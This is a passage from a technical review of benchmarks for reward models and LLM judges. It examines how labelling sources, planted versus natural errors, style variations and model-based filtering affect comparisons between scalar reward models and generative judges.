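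The penalty is big enough to affect the comparison with scalar reward models. GPT-4o scored almost 8 points below the best scalar model on JudgeBench, and adding back the 8.4 points would put it level. In their abstract, Tan and colleagues cite GPT-4o as their example of a strong model that barely beats guessing, although it is the only model their pipeline puts at a disadvantage. Comparisons of the two kinds of evaluator on JudgeBench would be fairer if they left out the generator, or at least didn't use it to represent generative judges.

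None of the scalar models in that comparison has the same penalty, since outsiders can't build a scalar model on GPT-4o, whose weights are private. An open-weight generator such as Llama 3.1 might put scalar models built on it at a disadvantage, because they share its knowledge and its gaps and so could be unsure about the same questions. But they don't solve the questions in writing, so their errors may overlap less with the generator's. The swap between GPT-4o and Claude doesn't test this, because no scalar model in the comparison is built on either. A direct test would generate one set of pairs with Llama and another with Qwen, then check whether scalar models built on each do worse on their own base model's pairs.

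Liu and colleagues also used GPT-4o to write most of RM-Bench. They argue that its preference for its own style can't have affected their results directly, since none of the reward models they tested was based on it. That is a fair defence of their own results, but it doesn't apply to later work that tests GPT-4o on the benchmark, such as Wu and colleagues' comparison of judges.

### Natural and planted errors

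JudgeBench's wrong responses contain natural errors, which GPT-4o made without being told to. Collecting such errors at scale requires an easy way to recognise mistakes, which exists for mathematics and code but not for most conversation, so benchmark builders often ask a model to write a bad response on purpose.

RM-Bench contains both types. For its mathematics and code items, Liu and colleagues sampled several responses from GPT-4o and kept a correct one and an incorrect one. For its chat items, they started from 519 prompts about facts and had GPT-4o write a correct response to each. They then asked GPT-4o to insert an error into its own response, giving it 23 examples of text altered in this way. Human annotators checked that the original was correct and that the altered version contained the error, and fewer than 200 prompts passed.

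The two types of error can look very different. One chat prompt asks what happened to Schrödinger's cat. The correct response says that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition. The corrupted one says "quantum entanglement" but still describes superposition, with a cat that is both alive and dead until observed, so the wrong term clashes with the rest of the sentence. One code item asks for a function that rounds a number to the nearest integer, with halves rounded away from zero. GPT-4o's incorrect solution uses Python's built-in `round` and explains that it rounds halves away from zero, but `round` rounds them to the nearest even number, so 14.5 becomes 14. The explanation is confident and plausible, and an evaluator trained on similar text may well have the same misconception.

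When Malik and colleagues compared the two methods while building RewardBench 2, reward models scored lowest on items whose rejected responses were all natural completions. This fits the contrast between the cat and the rounding function, and it means that a benchmark made of planted errors can overstate how well an evaluator will do in practice. In best-of-N sampling, for example, all the mistakes come from a model's attempts to answer well.

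But a drop in reward models' scores shows that a benchmark favours one type of evaluator only if generative judges' scores drop by a different amount. There are reasons to expect a difference. A judge that works out its own answer can catch a natural error no matter how plausible the explanation, provided it doesn't make the same mistake. Planted errors, by contrast, come from a few standard methods, and scalar reward models can learn to recognise them if their training data used the same methods.

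The best available evidence on the first point comes from the 8-billion-parameter model built by Wu and colleagues, which can judge with or without reasoning. On RM-Bench, reasoning raised its accuracy by only 1.2 points on chat, where the errors are planted, but by 13.7 on mathematics and 10.9 on code, where they are natural. However, the domains also differ in subject. Chat items depend on facts, which a model can seldom work out by reasoning, so the same pattern might appear even if every error were natural. Separating the two explanations would require both natural and planted errors for the same mathematics prompts.

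One training set closely matches one benchmark domain. *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) presents 8,504 preference pairs for training evaluators to resist superficially attractive responses. For 3,062 of these pairs, GPT-4 rewrote the user's instruction as a similar but different one, then answered the altered version. That answer, polished but off topic, became the rejected response. The chosen response, usually plainer, came from a weaker model or an existing data set.

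The rejected responses in RewardBench 2's Focus domain are of the same kind as those in OffsetBias. A scalar reward model trained on OffsetBias, or on pairs made the same way, has therefore already been trained on the kind of comparison Focus tests, which could explain why scalar models' Focus scores depend so heavily on their preference data.

Planted errors are also hard to control. Park and colleagues first asked GPT-4 for wrong answers that would exploit a particular bias, but it was poor at producing them at the right level of difficulty. Asking for a particular type of fault, such as a false fact, a missing part or a departure from the instruction, worked better. They then had GPT-4 check that each bad response was wrong, because some turned out to be correct. Builders who plant errors need a similar check and should report scores on planted and natural errors separately.

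### Matched and mismatched style

Even when one model writes both responses, builders have to decide whether the better one should also look better. Liu and colleagues tested every combination of three styles. GPT-4o's responses are normally detailed and formatted with Markdown (headings, bold text and lists), which gave the first style. The researchers had it remove the formatting for the second and then summarise the plain text for the third. In the chat domain, the correct responses average 423, 351 and 40 tokens in the three styles.

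The correct and incorrect responses each come in three styles, so every prompt yields nine comparisons:

| | Incorrect, concise | Incorrect, detailed | Incorrect, detailed with Markdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Correct, concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct, detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct, detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Normal accuracy is the average over the three comparisons in which both responses have the same style. Easy accuracy covers the comparisons in which the correct response has the richer style, and Hard accuracy covers those in which the incorrect response does. All three levels use the same prompts, so their names don't refer to the difficulty of the questions.

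Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a scalar reward model, URM-LLaMa-3-8B, and the item about Schrödinger's cat. The model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence response and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", so it got the Normal comparison right by 0.01. It gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong response, with an added clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, so it got the Hard comparison wrong. The added clause raised the score by 0.19, nineteen times the difference between using the correct term and the wrong one.

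Easy and Hard accuracy are best read together. An evaluator that ignored the content and always chose the richer style would score 100% on Easy, 50% on Normal and 0% on Hard. One that always chose the plainer style would score 0%, 50% and 100% on the same three. The difference between Easy and Hard therefore indicates how much an evaluator favours rich style, while a high Hard score alone may only reflect a preference for short responses.

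Wu and colleagues concluded from results on RM-Bench that generative models excel on Hard while scalar models dominate on Easy. The table gives some of their results, with averages calculated from their full list. The average for judges covers the 18 models that write a verdict and leaves out Wu and colleagues' own model and one hybrid.

| | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
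| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (scalar) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 42 |
| GPT-4o (judge) | 83.4 | 75.6 | 58.7 | 25 |
| Average of 15 scalar models | 81.7 | 69.9 | 47.7 | 34 |
| Average of 18 judges | 83.0 | 77.1 | 65.8 | 17 |
| Fast-slow model, letter only | 79.4 | 80.1 | 81.5 | −2 |
| Fast-slow model, always reasoning | 89.5 | 87.8 | 87.4 | 2 |

The results support the claim about Hard. On average, judges outscore scalar models by 18 points on Hard, 7 on Normal and 1 on Easy, so the choice of style alone can change the gap by about 17 points. The Skywork scalar model beats GPT-4o by 5.6 points on Easy but trails it by 12.1 on Hard. There are exceptions, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose Hard score of 45.9 is below the scalar average.

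The claim about Easy is much weaker, because it depends on which models count as generative. Wu and colleagues' list of generative models includes eight chat models trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses preference pairs but no separate reward model. Researchers can use such a model as an evaluator by comparing the probability it assigns to a response with the probability assigned by the model it was trained from. This gives each response a number but no written verdict. Scalar models lead on Easy by a little under 2 points if the DPO models count as generative, and judges lead by about 1 point otherwise, so neither kind dominates.

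The last two rows of the table suggest that reasoning isn't what stops judges from being swayed by style. In the fast-slow model, reasoning adds 10 points on Easy, 8 on Normal and 6 on Hard. Even when the model writes only a letter, it does no worse on Hard than on Easy, so reasoning had no preference for rich style to correct. This may be because the model, unlike a scalar one, takes both responses as input together, or because it was trained on a different mix of data.

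The older scalar models probably favour style because they can't identify which response is correct. The Skywork model averages 95.7 on safety items, where it is usually obvious whether a response refuses, but Liu and colleagues report Hard accuracies of 28.4 on mathematics and 30.7 on code. If an evaluator can barely distinguish a right solution from a wrong one, even a slight preference for headings will decide most comparisons. If this is right, anything that makes an evaluator better at judging content should raise its Hard score, including a better base model or more preference data.

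A newer scalar model's score supports this. Wu and colleagues give Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B an overall RM-Bench score of 82.6 but no breakdown. The overall score is the average of Easy, Normal and Hard, and the highest Easy and Normal scores on their list are 93.6 and 88.1. Unless the Skywork model beats those scores, it must score at least 66 on Hard, which is 10 points above the best of the 15 scalar models in the table and level with the average judge. Much of the 18-point gap on Hard may therefore be due to the age of the scalar models on the list.

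The comparisons a benchmark should include depend on how the evaluator will be used. In best-of-N sampling, all the candidates come from one model and tend to look alike, so Normal accuracy is the closest match. In reinforcement learning, the model in training will drift towards whatever style the evaluator rewards, so Hard accuracy matters more.

Liu and colleagues found some evidence for this in four existing reward models and the chatbots that other researchers had trained with them. The reward models with higher Hard accuracy on chat produced chatbots that relied less on style. Across mathematics, code and safety tasks, RM-Bench scores correlated at 0.55 with the trained models' results, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. With so few reward models, neither correlation is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

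### Tests that plant a bias

Some benchmarks go further and give the worse response a feature known to mislead evaluators. In OffsetBias, Park and colleagues introduced EvalBiasBench, a benchmark of this type with 80 hand-edited pairs covering six biases. The wrong response might, for example, be much longer, be full of specific figures, or answer a question quoted in the user's text instead of the user's own request. Park and colleagues edited each pair until they all agreed on which response was correct.

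Reward models reportedly resisted these traps better than the generative judges of 2024 did, but the way Park and colleagues found the traps put judges at a disadvantage. They ran six language models as judges (including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two trained judges, Auto-J and Prometheus 2), studied their mistakes and guessed what had caused them. They kept a suspected bias if further examples of it misled most of the models. They included no scalar reward models in this search, so the benchmark collects weaknesses found in judges and would miss any specific to scalar models.

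Many judges of the time also performed very poorly. LLMBar is an earlier benchmark with polished responses that fail to follow the instruction. On its adversarial part, Park and colleagues measured 79.0% accuracy for GPT-4o but 27.4% for Auto-J, which is far worse than guessing.

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides a fairer test, JudgeBiasBench, which covers 11 generative judges and 7 scalar reward models. It defines a bias as a reaction to something irrelevant to quality and excludes failures of knowledge or reasoning. By that definition, the preference for familiar knowledge, one of Park and colleagues' six biases, is an error rather than a bias.

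Zhou and colleagues started from pairs with human preference labels. For seven biases involving surface features, such as length, formatting, confident tone and citations, they had Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite both responses, weakening the feature in the better one and adding it to the worse one. For two biases involving identity, they added a statement of gender or race to the start of the better response. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged the altered pairs, and they kept only those where its judgement still matched the human label.

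Three more biases apply only to judges, because they depend on the model seeing both responses together. They come from the order of the responses, a claim that most people prefer the worse one, and a phrase between the two that makes the second look like a correction of the first.

The score is the share of correct verdicts that become wrong after the change:

$$\text{bias sensitivity} = \frac{\text{items correct before and wrong after}}{\text{items correct before}}.$$

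Zhou and colleagues' overall scores, where lower is better, cover all twelve biases for judges but only nine for scalar models. The next table uses the nine shared biases for both, weighted by number of items, as in the original.

| Evaluator | Kind | Bias sensitivity (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Prompted judge | 8.5 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | Prompted judge | 9.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B versions | Scalar | 11.4 each |
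| DeepSeek-R1 | Prompted judge | 12.0 |
| o4-mini | Prompted judge | 14.1 |
| Five other scalar models | Scalar | 20.6 to 26.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Prompted judge | 20.8 |
| Selene-1-Mini (built on Llama 3.1 8B) | Trained judge | 27.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Prompted judge | 34.5 |
| Auto-J | Trained judge | 46.7 |
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | Trained judge | 51.8 |

The 2024 result still holds for the judges of 2024. All seven scalar models are less sensitive to bias than GPT-3.5, Auto-J and Prometheus 2, three judges that Park and colleagues also tested. It also holds for the small models that can be compared directly. Skywork-Reward-V2 is about half as sensitive as Qwen3-8B, on which one version of it is built, and all five scalar models built on Llama 3.1 8B do better than Selene, a judge with the same base model. But the result no longer holds for all generative judges, because two large prompted judges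 do slightly better than the best scalar models.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the strong judges' results to reasoning. The results on the shared biases only weakly support this, because Kimi-K2-Instruct, which they don't describe as having advanced reasoning, did better than both DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini.

The differences at the top of the table are too small to rank the two kinds of evaluator. Rewriting a pair changes some close verdicts whether or not it introduces a bias, and the measure counts only changes for the worse. The Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 changed from right to wrong on 288 items and from wrong to right on 243, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.056). Its accuracy fell by 1.5 points overall. Over all twelve biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell by 2.1 points and Auto-J's by 21.

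Zhou and colleagues' filtering may favour generative judges. After adding the bias, they checked the pairs with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong generative judge, and removed those on which it disagreed with the human label. The bias may have fooled Gemini on some of those pairs, and similar judges would probably have failed on them too. No equivalent check removed pairs that fool scalar models.

On the other hand, leaving out the three biases that don't apply to scalar models ignores an advantage of those models, because the order of the responses can't affect a model that scores them one at a time. If scalar models received a sensitivity of zero for all three, the Skywork-Reward-V2 models would average 7.6% over the twelve biases, lower than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 10.2%.

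Results for individual biases vary more than the averages. Scalar models were more sensitive to statements of gender and race, with averages of 26% and 32% against 18% and 24% for judges. Part of this effect may be unrelated to identity, because "I am a woman" is irrelevant to most questions and an evaluator might score the answer lower for that reason. Adding an equally irrelevant but neutral sentence instead would show how much of the effect is due to identity.

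The two Skywork-Reward-V2 models had length sensitivities of 12.5% and 15.5%, compared with 22.5% for DeepSeek-R1 and 30.5% for o4-mini. This is the reverse of the pattern on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons, and more evidence that the bias of older scalar models toward long, well-formatted responses isn't inherent to the scalar design.

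## Labelling which response is better

Benchmark builders who plant an error in a response know that response is the worse one. For other responses, they ask a language model, ask people or run a program that checks the answer. A benchmark score measures agreement with these labels, so it equals the evaluator's true accuracy only if all the labels are correct. When a label is wrong, an evaluator gets the point for making the same mistake as the labeller and loses it for judging the item correctly.

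### Labels from a language model

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *RMB*, used GPT-4 Turbo to label about 17,000 pairs in a benchmark that they first released in 2024. They took a little over 3,000 prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collected responses from 14 language models. About two thirds of the prompts test helpfulness, and the rest are dangerous requests that test harmlessness. The labels came from a four-step procedure:

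1. GPT-4 read the prompt and listed up to five key features that a good response to it should have.
2. It then read each response on its own and gave it a score from 1 to 5, depending on how many of the features it had. Half points were allowed.
3. Two responses to the same prompt with different scores could form a pair, with the higher-scoring one as the chosen response. Pairs with a gap of 2.5 points or more were left out as too easy.
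4. A response that outscored at least two others could become the winner of a best-of-N list, with between two and five losers. An evaluator passes the list only if it prefers the winner to every loser.

Suppose four responses score 4.5, 3.5, 3 and 1.5. They form five eligible pairs, since only the gap between 4.5 and 1.5 is too large. The responses scoring 4.5 and 3.5 can both be winners, so the winner of a list is not always the best response to the prompt.

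To test the labels, three student annotators compared a sample of 200 pairs. They agreed with GPT-4 on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs, and with one another on 70% and 86%. Zhou and colleagues also built a separate "golden set" of comparisons on which all three annotators agreed. There, GPT-4 matched the annotators on 84.7% of the helpfulness comparisons and 97.6% of the harmlessness ones. The check on the 200 pairs was not fully independent of GPT-4, because the annotators worked from lists of key features, some of which GPT-4 had written. (Claude 3 Opus had written five more for each prompt.)

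Zhou and colleagues conclude that generative models show great promise as reward models, but this holds only for the strongest judges. Four of the top five evaluators on their leaderboard are judges, led by GPT-4o (73.8 overall) and Qwen2-72B (72.3). The best scalar model, Starling-RM-34B, scored 71.2. On average, however, the 11 generative models scored 62.8 and the 8 scalar models 63.6. Size may explain some of the top judges' lead, since Qwen2-72B has twice as many parameters as the largest scalar model on the leaderboard.

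The best-of-N lists reduced the judges' advantage. Judges scored 19.1 points lower on helpfulness and 22.2 lower on harmlessness than they did on pairs, while scalar models dropped by 16.7 and 15.8. Zhou and colleagues note that some judges gave neutral verdicts on harmlessness items because of their own safety policies. They also say that two trained judges, Skywork-Critic 70B and 8B, are exceptions that do relatively well on lists. This apparent exception is probably due to a data error, because each critic has exactly the same harmlessness score on lists as on pairs (61.4 for one and 57.8 for the other), which is very unlikely to happen twice by chance.

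Zhou and colleagues suggest that judges do well because they reason explicitly and work from written criteria, much as people do. Their experiments give this limited support, since asking for a chain of thought helped an 8-billion-parameter judge but made no significant difference to larger ones. GPT-4, which produced the labels, also wrote criteria and reasoned about them. Judges that work in a similar way might agree with GPT-4 even when it is wrong, which would inflate their scores.

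### How shared errors raise agreement

Suppose a labelling judge and two evaluators are each right on 80% of pairs. One evaluator's errors are independent of the judge's, while the other tends to fail on the same pairs as the judge. Each pair has only one wrong choice, so an evaluator agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong.

If the errors are independent, both are right with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$ and both are wrong with probability $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$, so measured agreement is 68%.

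For the other evaluator, assume a correlation of 0.5 between its errors and the labeller's. Let $W_E$ equal 1 when the evaluator is wrong and 0 when it is right, and define $W_L$ in the same way for the labeller. Each has a mean of 0.2 and a variance of $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$, so their covariance is $0.5 \times 0.16 = 0.08$. The probability that both are wrong is the product of the means plus the covariance:

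$$P(W_E = 1, W_L = 1) = 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12.$$

The evaluator is wrong with probability 0.20. Both the evaluator and the labeller are wrong with probability 0.12, so the evaluator alone is wrong with probability 0.08. By symmetry, the labeller alone is also wrong with probability 0.08, and both are right with probability 0.72.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 0.64 | 0.72 |
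| Only the evaluator wrong | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Only the labeller wrong | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Both wrong | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| **Measured agreement** | **68%** | **84%** |

The two evaluators are equally accurate, yet the benchmark puts them 16 points apart. The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption for the sake of the example, and builders would have to measure the real value for each evaluator. In general, if the labeller is right with probability $a$, the evaluator with probability $e$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, agreement is

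$$A = ae + (1-a)(1-e) + 2\rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,e(1-e)}.$$

If the labels and the evaluator are each correct on 80% of pairs, every 0.1 of correlation between their errors adds 3.2 points to the evaluator's score. On RMB's helpfulness pairs, GPT-4o leads Starling-RM-34B by 81.5 to 77.4. At 80% accuracy, a difference of about 0.13 in that correlation would be enough to produce the same lead between two equally accurate evaluators.

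To measure the correlation between the labeller's errors and the evaluators', benchmark builders must have both judge items whose correct labels are known from another source. Zhou and colleagues do not report such a measurement, but their figures suggest that the labeller and the evaluators share errors. If their errors were independent, no evaluator could agree with the labels more often than the labels are right. Suppose GPT-4's helpfulness labels are right 84.7% of the time, as they were on the golden set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with 83.8% of the helpfulness labels, so if its errors were independent of GPT-4's, it would have to be right 99% of the time.

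The annotators' agreement gives a more generous estimate. They agree with one another 70% of the time, so if their errors are independent, each is right about 82% of the time. Their 75.4% agreement with GPT-4 then implies that about 90% of GPT-4's labels are correct, and Claude would need to be right 92% of the time. That is possible but would be impressive on questions where the annotators disagree so often. Neither estimate is precise, because the annotators' errors may not be independent and the golden set covers different prompts.

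Scalar models show the same pattern. Eurus-RM-7B, a small scalar model, agreed with 81.8% of the helpfulness labels, slightly more than GPT-4o did. Many preference data sets contain labels written by language models, so scalar models trained on them can learn those models' mistakes. RMB's labels may therefore raise the scores of both kinds of evaluator, and we can't tell from the leaderboard which kind gains more. One could test this by relabelling the responses with Claude 3 Opus, which matched the helpfulness part of the golden set as well as GPT-4 did (85.4%), and seeing which evaluators' scores change.

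### Labels from human votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, deliberately avoided using language models as labellers. In their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), people labelled one set of pairs and programs labelled another. The human-labelled set comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a prompt, see responses from two anonymous models and vote for the response they prefer. Frick and colleagues sampled 50,000 of these comparisons among 20 well-known models, removed duplicates, personal information and potentially harmful conversations, and drew 16,038 pairs from the rest. The votes came from 6,120 people, and the prompts are in more than 121 languages.

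The next table shows how often evaluators agreed with the voters, excluding ties, with separate results for mathematics prompts and for pairs in which the shorter response won. The averages, calculated from the published results, cover 13 scalar models and 13 judge set-ups (seven language models, six of them tested with two prompts). The judges listed individually used Arena-Hard's judging prompt.

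| Evaluator | Kind | All pairs | Mathematics | Shorter response won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | Judge | 67.7 | 72.6 | 52.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Judge | 67.3 | 71.8 | 52.3 |
| Athene-RM-70B | Scalar | 66.6 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 62.4 | 60.7 | 54.7 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Scalar | 59.3 | 61.6 | 62.7 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | Scalar | 59.1 | 59.0 | 54.0 |
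| Average of 13 judge set-ups | | 65.3 | 67.4 | 50.6 |
| Average of 13 scalar models | | 61.0 | 61.1 | 50.5 |
| Always choosing the longer response | | 59.8 | 57.5 | 6.1 |

Judges lead by about 4 points on average, but the best scalar model is only 1 point behind the best judge. Four of the people who built PPE also worked on Athene, the language model project this scalar model belongs to. The true difference may be larger than the measured one, because noisy labels shrink measured gaps. If each vote has an 80% chance of matching some correct answer, and the voters' mistakes are independent of the evaluators' mistakes, the formula above gives a measured gap of 6 points for a true gap of 10.

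Researchers disagree about whether crowd votes are a good standard. The main objection is that voters reward style and length when they can't tell which response is correct. Tan and colleagues argued this for JudgeBench, and Malik and colleagues chose accuracy tests for RewardBench 2 partly because pairwise preferences are subjective. PPE's data give the objection some support. A rule that always chooses the longer response agrees with voters 59.8% of the time, more often than five of the 13 scalar models do.

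Judges and scalar models both scored about 50% on pairs where the shorter response won, so the judges' overall lead must come from the other pairs, most of which the longer response won. Their lead would be smaller in a set of votes where shorter responses won more often. This doesn't prove that the judges were choosing responses for their length, since a longer response can be better.

Frick and colleagues, by contrast, argue that votes from thousands of people on their own prompts represent what real users want. The votes reflect more than length, because GPT-4o predicts them 8 points better than the length rule does. The difference grows to 15 points on mathematics prompts, where correctness should matter most. If voters ignored correctness, being good at mathematics would give an evaluator little advantage on those prompts.

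Frick and colleagues also tested whether agreement with voters predicts useful results. They used nine scalar reward models to choose training data for nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B, then put the trained models on Chatbot Arena, where the models received 12,190 votes in six days. A reward model's accuracy on the human set predicted the resulting chatbot's popularity better than the reward model's results on the program-checked set did.

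That result is less decisive than it sounds because the test and the outcome both consist of Chatbot Arena votes. If voters like long, well-formatted responses, a reward model that favours such responses will score well on the test and produce chatbots that voters like. Frick and colleagues repeated the analysis with popularity scores adjusted for style. The correlations with the human set fell slightly, while those with the program-checked set did not change. Style therefore seems to account for a small part of the relationship.

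The relationship can be weak for an individual reward model. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, which Park and colleagues trained on their OffsetBias data, agreed with voters less often than the length rule did, yet the chatbot trained with it came fourth of the nine and beat the original Llama model. The experiment included no generative judges, so it doesn't show whether a judge's lead on crowd votes would produce a better chatbot.

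### Labels from a program

PPE's other set takes its prompts from five existing tests with automatic marking: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH, GPQA (science), MBPP-Plus (programming) and IFEval (following instructions). Frick and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each prompt from one of four language models, and each test's own program marked them as correct or incorrect. They discarded prompts whose responses were all correct or all incorrect, and most of those where fewer than 10% or more than 90% were correct. One purpose of the 10% rule was to remove multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly by luck, despite nonsensical reasoning. This left 2,555 prompts with 81,760 responses.

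Judges can't easily compare 32 responses at once, so Frick and colleagues also drew five pairs from each prompt's responses. Each pair has one correct and one incorrect response by the same model. The table gives accuracy on these pairs, including averages for all six judge set-ups (three language models with two prompts each) and all nine scalar models.

| | MMLU-Pro | MATH | GPQA | MBPP-Plus | IFEval | Mean |
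| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Arena-Hard prompt | 81 | 86 | 63 | 54 | 58 | 68 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AlpacaEval prompt | 66 | 63 | 56 | 52 | 57 | 59 |
| Athene-RM-70B (scalar) | 77 | 79 | 59 | 68 | 62 | 69 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B (scalar) | 62 | 68 | 55 | 74 | 62 | 64 |
| Average of 6 judge set-ups | 69 | 72 | 57 | 54 | 57 | 61 |
| Average of 9 scalar models | 66 | 70 | 56 | 58 | 60 | 62 |

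On program-checked labels, the six generative judge set-ups and nine scalar reward models are almost level. On human votes, the same judges lead by 3.9 points, so switching to program-checked labels moves the comparison about 4.5 points towards scalar models. This is surprising, because reasoning should help a judge most on questions with checkable answers.

The judges led slightly on knowledge and mathematics, but they trailed on instruction following and on code, where they were only a little better than chance. All three judges predate models that reason at length, which did far better on JudgeBench's coding pairs. A current reasoning model would probably score considerably higher than the judges in this table.

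The wording of the judging prompt also has a large effect on scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 23 points higher on MATH with the Arena-Hard prompt, which tells the judge to write its own answer first, than with the AlpacaEval prompt. With the Arena-Hard prompt, the three judges average about 65 and lead the scalar models by 3 points. With the AlpacaEval prompt, they average 58 and trail by 4. The judges have a larger lead on the human votes with either prompt, so the shift towards scalar models occurs with both, but its size varies.

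Always choosing the longer response scores 46% on this set and only 31% on programming, where the longer solution is usually wrong. A preference for length that helps an evaluator agree with voters therefore lowers its score here. The OffsetBias reward model benefits most from the switch from human votes to program-checked pairs. It has the third-highest mean of all 15 evaluators on the program-checked pairs, but failed to beat the length rule on human votes.

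### The same evaluators on all three kinds of label

Seven evaluators appear on RMB's leaderboard and in both parts of PPE. Two are judges (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B), and five are scalar models (two from Skywork, two from InternLM, and ArmoRM). The table shows their average accuracy on RMB's helpfulness pairs and on both parts of PPE, where each judge's score is the average over its two prompts.

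The lower half of the table comes from *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which includes a scalar model (DeepSeek-BTRM-27B) and a generative judge as baselines for a new method. Its RMB figures cover the whole benchmark.

| | GPT-4's scores (RMB) | Human votes (PPE) | Program (PPE) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two judges | 82.5 | 65.6 | 62 |
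| Five scalar models | 75.3 | 60.5 | 60 |
| **Judges minus scalar models** | **+7.1** | **+5.0** | **+2** |
| Baseline judge | 64.8 | 64.2 | 58.8 |
| DeepSeek-BTRM-27B (scalar) | 57.9 | 68.3 | 66.7 |
| **Judge minus scalar model** | **+6.9** | **−4.1** | **−7.9** |

In both comparisons, judges do best relative to scalar models on pairs labelled by GPT-4 and worst on pairs checked by a program. In the pair tested by Liu and colleagues, the scalar model is ahead of the judge on both parts of PPE but well behind on RMB. Its margin over the judge is 11 points lower on RMB than on PPE's human votes, and almost 15 points lower than on PPE's program-checked pairs.

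The order is what one would expect if judges shared GPT-4's errors, but the evidence that they do is weak. Among the seven evaluators, the judges' lead over scalar models is larger on RMB than on the human votes mostly because one scalar model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, did badly on RMB. Without it, the lead is 4.6 points on RMB and 4.1 on the votes. RMB's scores are also much further from the 50% that guessing would yield, which leaves room for a larger gap between judges and scalar models.

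These benchmarks differ in more than their labels. The figures from Liu and colleagues include RMB's dangerous requests, which PPE leaves out, and a scalar model with little safety training could lose many points there. To isolate the effect of the labels, benchmark builders would have to keep the prompts and responses fixed and label them in all three ways. This would be fairly easy for code and mathematics, because the 81,760 responses in PPE already have program labels, and a language model and a group of annotators could each label a sample of pairs drawn from them.

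### The price of checkable labels

A program that compares a final answer with a key does not judge writing style and shares no training data with the evaluators. It can still make mistakes, such as rejecting a correct answer in an unusual format, but these have little to do with why an evaluator goes wrong. So $\rho$ in the formula above should be close to zero, and neither kind of evaluator gains from agreeing with a mistaken label.

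The disadvantage of program-checked labels is that most requests have no answer to check. Code, reasoning, and questions with a given set of options or a source text make up 32% of RMB's helpfulness prompts, and some of these still call for judgement, such as requests for relationship advice. A benchmark that accepts only program-checked labels has to leave out nearly all of the rest, which includes translation, summaries, role play and brainstorming. Replacing the labelling judge with a program therefore removes one possible source of bias but restricts the prompts, which can introduce another.

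A program also tests only one aspect of a response. Frick and colleagues assume that an expert would always prefer a correct response to an incorrect one. That is reasonable for a mathematics problem, but less so for IFEval, where a response can satisfy a word-count rule and still be poor.

Malik and colleagues extended checking to ordinary users' prompts in two of RewardBench 2's domains. They used majority voting for the users' mathematics questions, which had no answer keys. This method treats the most common answer among many responses as correct. It is a form of labelling by language models, and it fails when most of them make the same mistake. Programs that extract answers from text are also unreliable, so Malik and colleagues then checked every item by hand. Hand-checking is practical for 183 prompts but would be expensive for the 17,000 pairs in RMB.

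For precise instruction following, they added a checkable rule to a user's prompt, and a program tested whether each response obeyed it. They also confirmed by hand that obeying the rule had not made the response worse in other ways. This method works for almost any subject, but the label depends on the added rule and is weak evidence of how well the response answers the original request.

Benchmark builders who use a language model to label the prompts a program can't check can use the checkable prompts to estimate how far to trust its labels. They can have the labelling model judge a few hundred program-checked pairs and compare its errors with those of each evaluator, which gives an estimate of $\rho$ for both generative judges and scalar reward models. The estimate may not carry over to other subjects, since two models that make the same algebra mistakes may still rank condolence letters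 differently. But if $\rho$ clearly differs between the two kinds of evaluator on the checkable pairs, that would be a reason to doubt any small lead on the rest.

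## Filtering pairs with strong models

Benchmark builders usually discard some of the items they label because the label may be wrong, neither response is clearly better, or almost every evaluator gets them right. Ambiguous pairs are common. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite two earlier data sets in which annotators agreed only 66% and 63% of the time. Easy pairs become more common as evaluators improve. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured 95.5% accuracy for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1,000 pairs from the original RewardBench, which leaves few pairs on which a better evaluator could outperform it.

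Builders often use a strong language model to make these cuts. An agreement filter keeps only items on which the model agrees with the label, to remove wrong labels and ambiguous pairs. A difficulty filter keeps only items that the model gets wrong or answers inconsistently, to remove easy ones. JudgeBiasBench used an agreement filter as its final check, requiring Gemini 2.5 Pro to agree with the human label. JudgeBench used a difficulty filter, dropping every question that GPT-4o always or never solved.

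Agreement filters remove ambiguous pairs less reliably than mislabelled ones. If two responses are equally good, the label and the model's verdict are both close to random. They match about half the time, so the filter keeps about half of these pairs.

### How RewardBench 2 filtered its Factuality items

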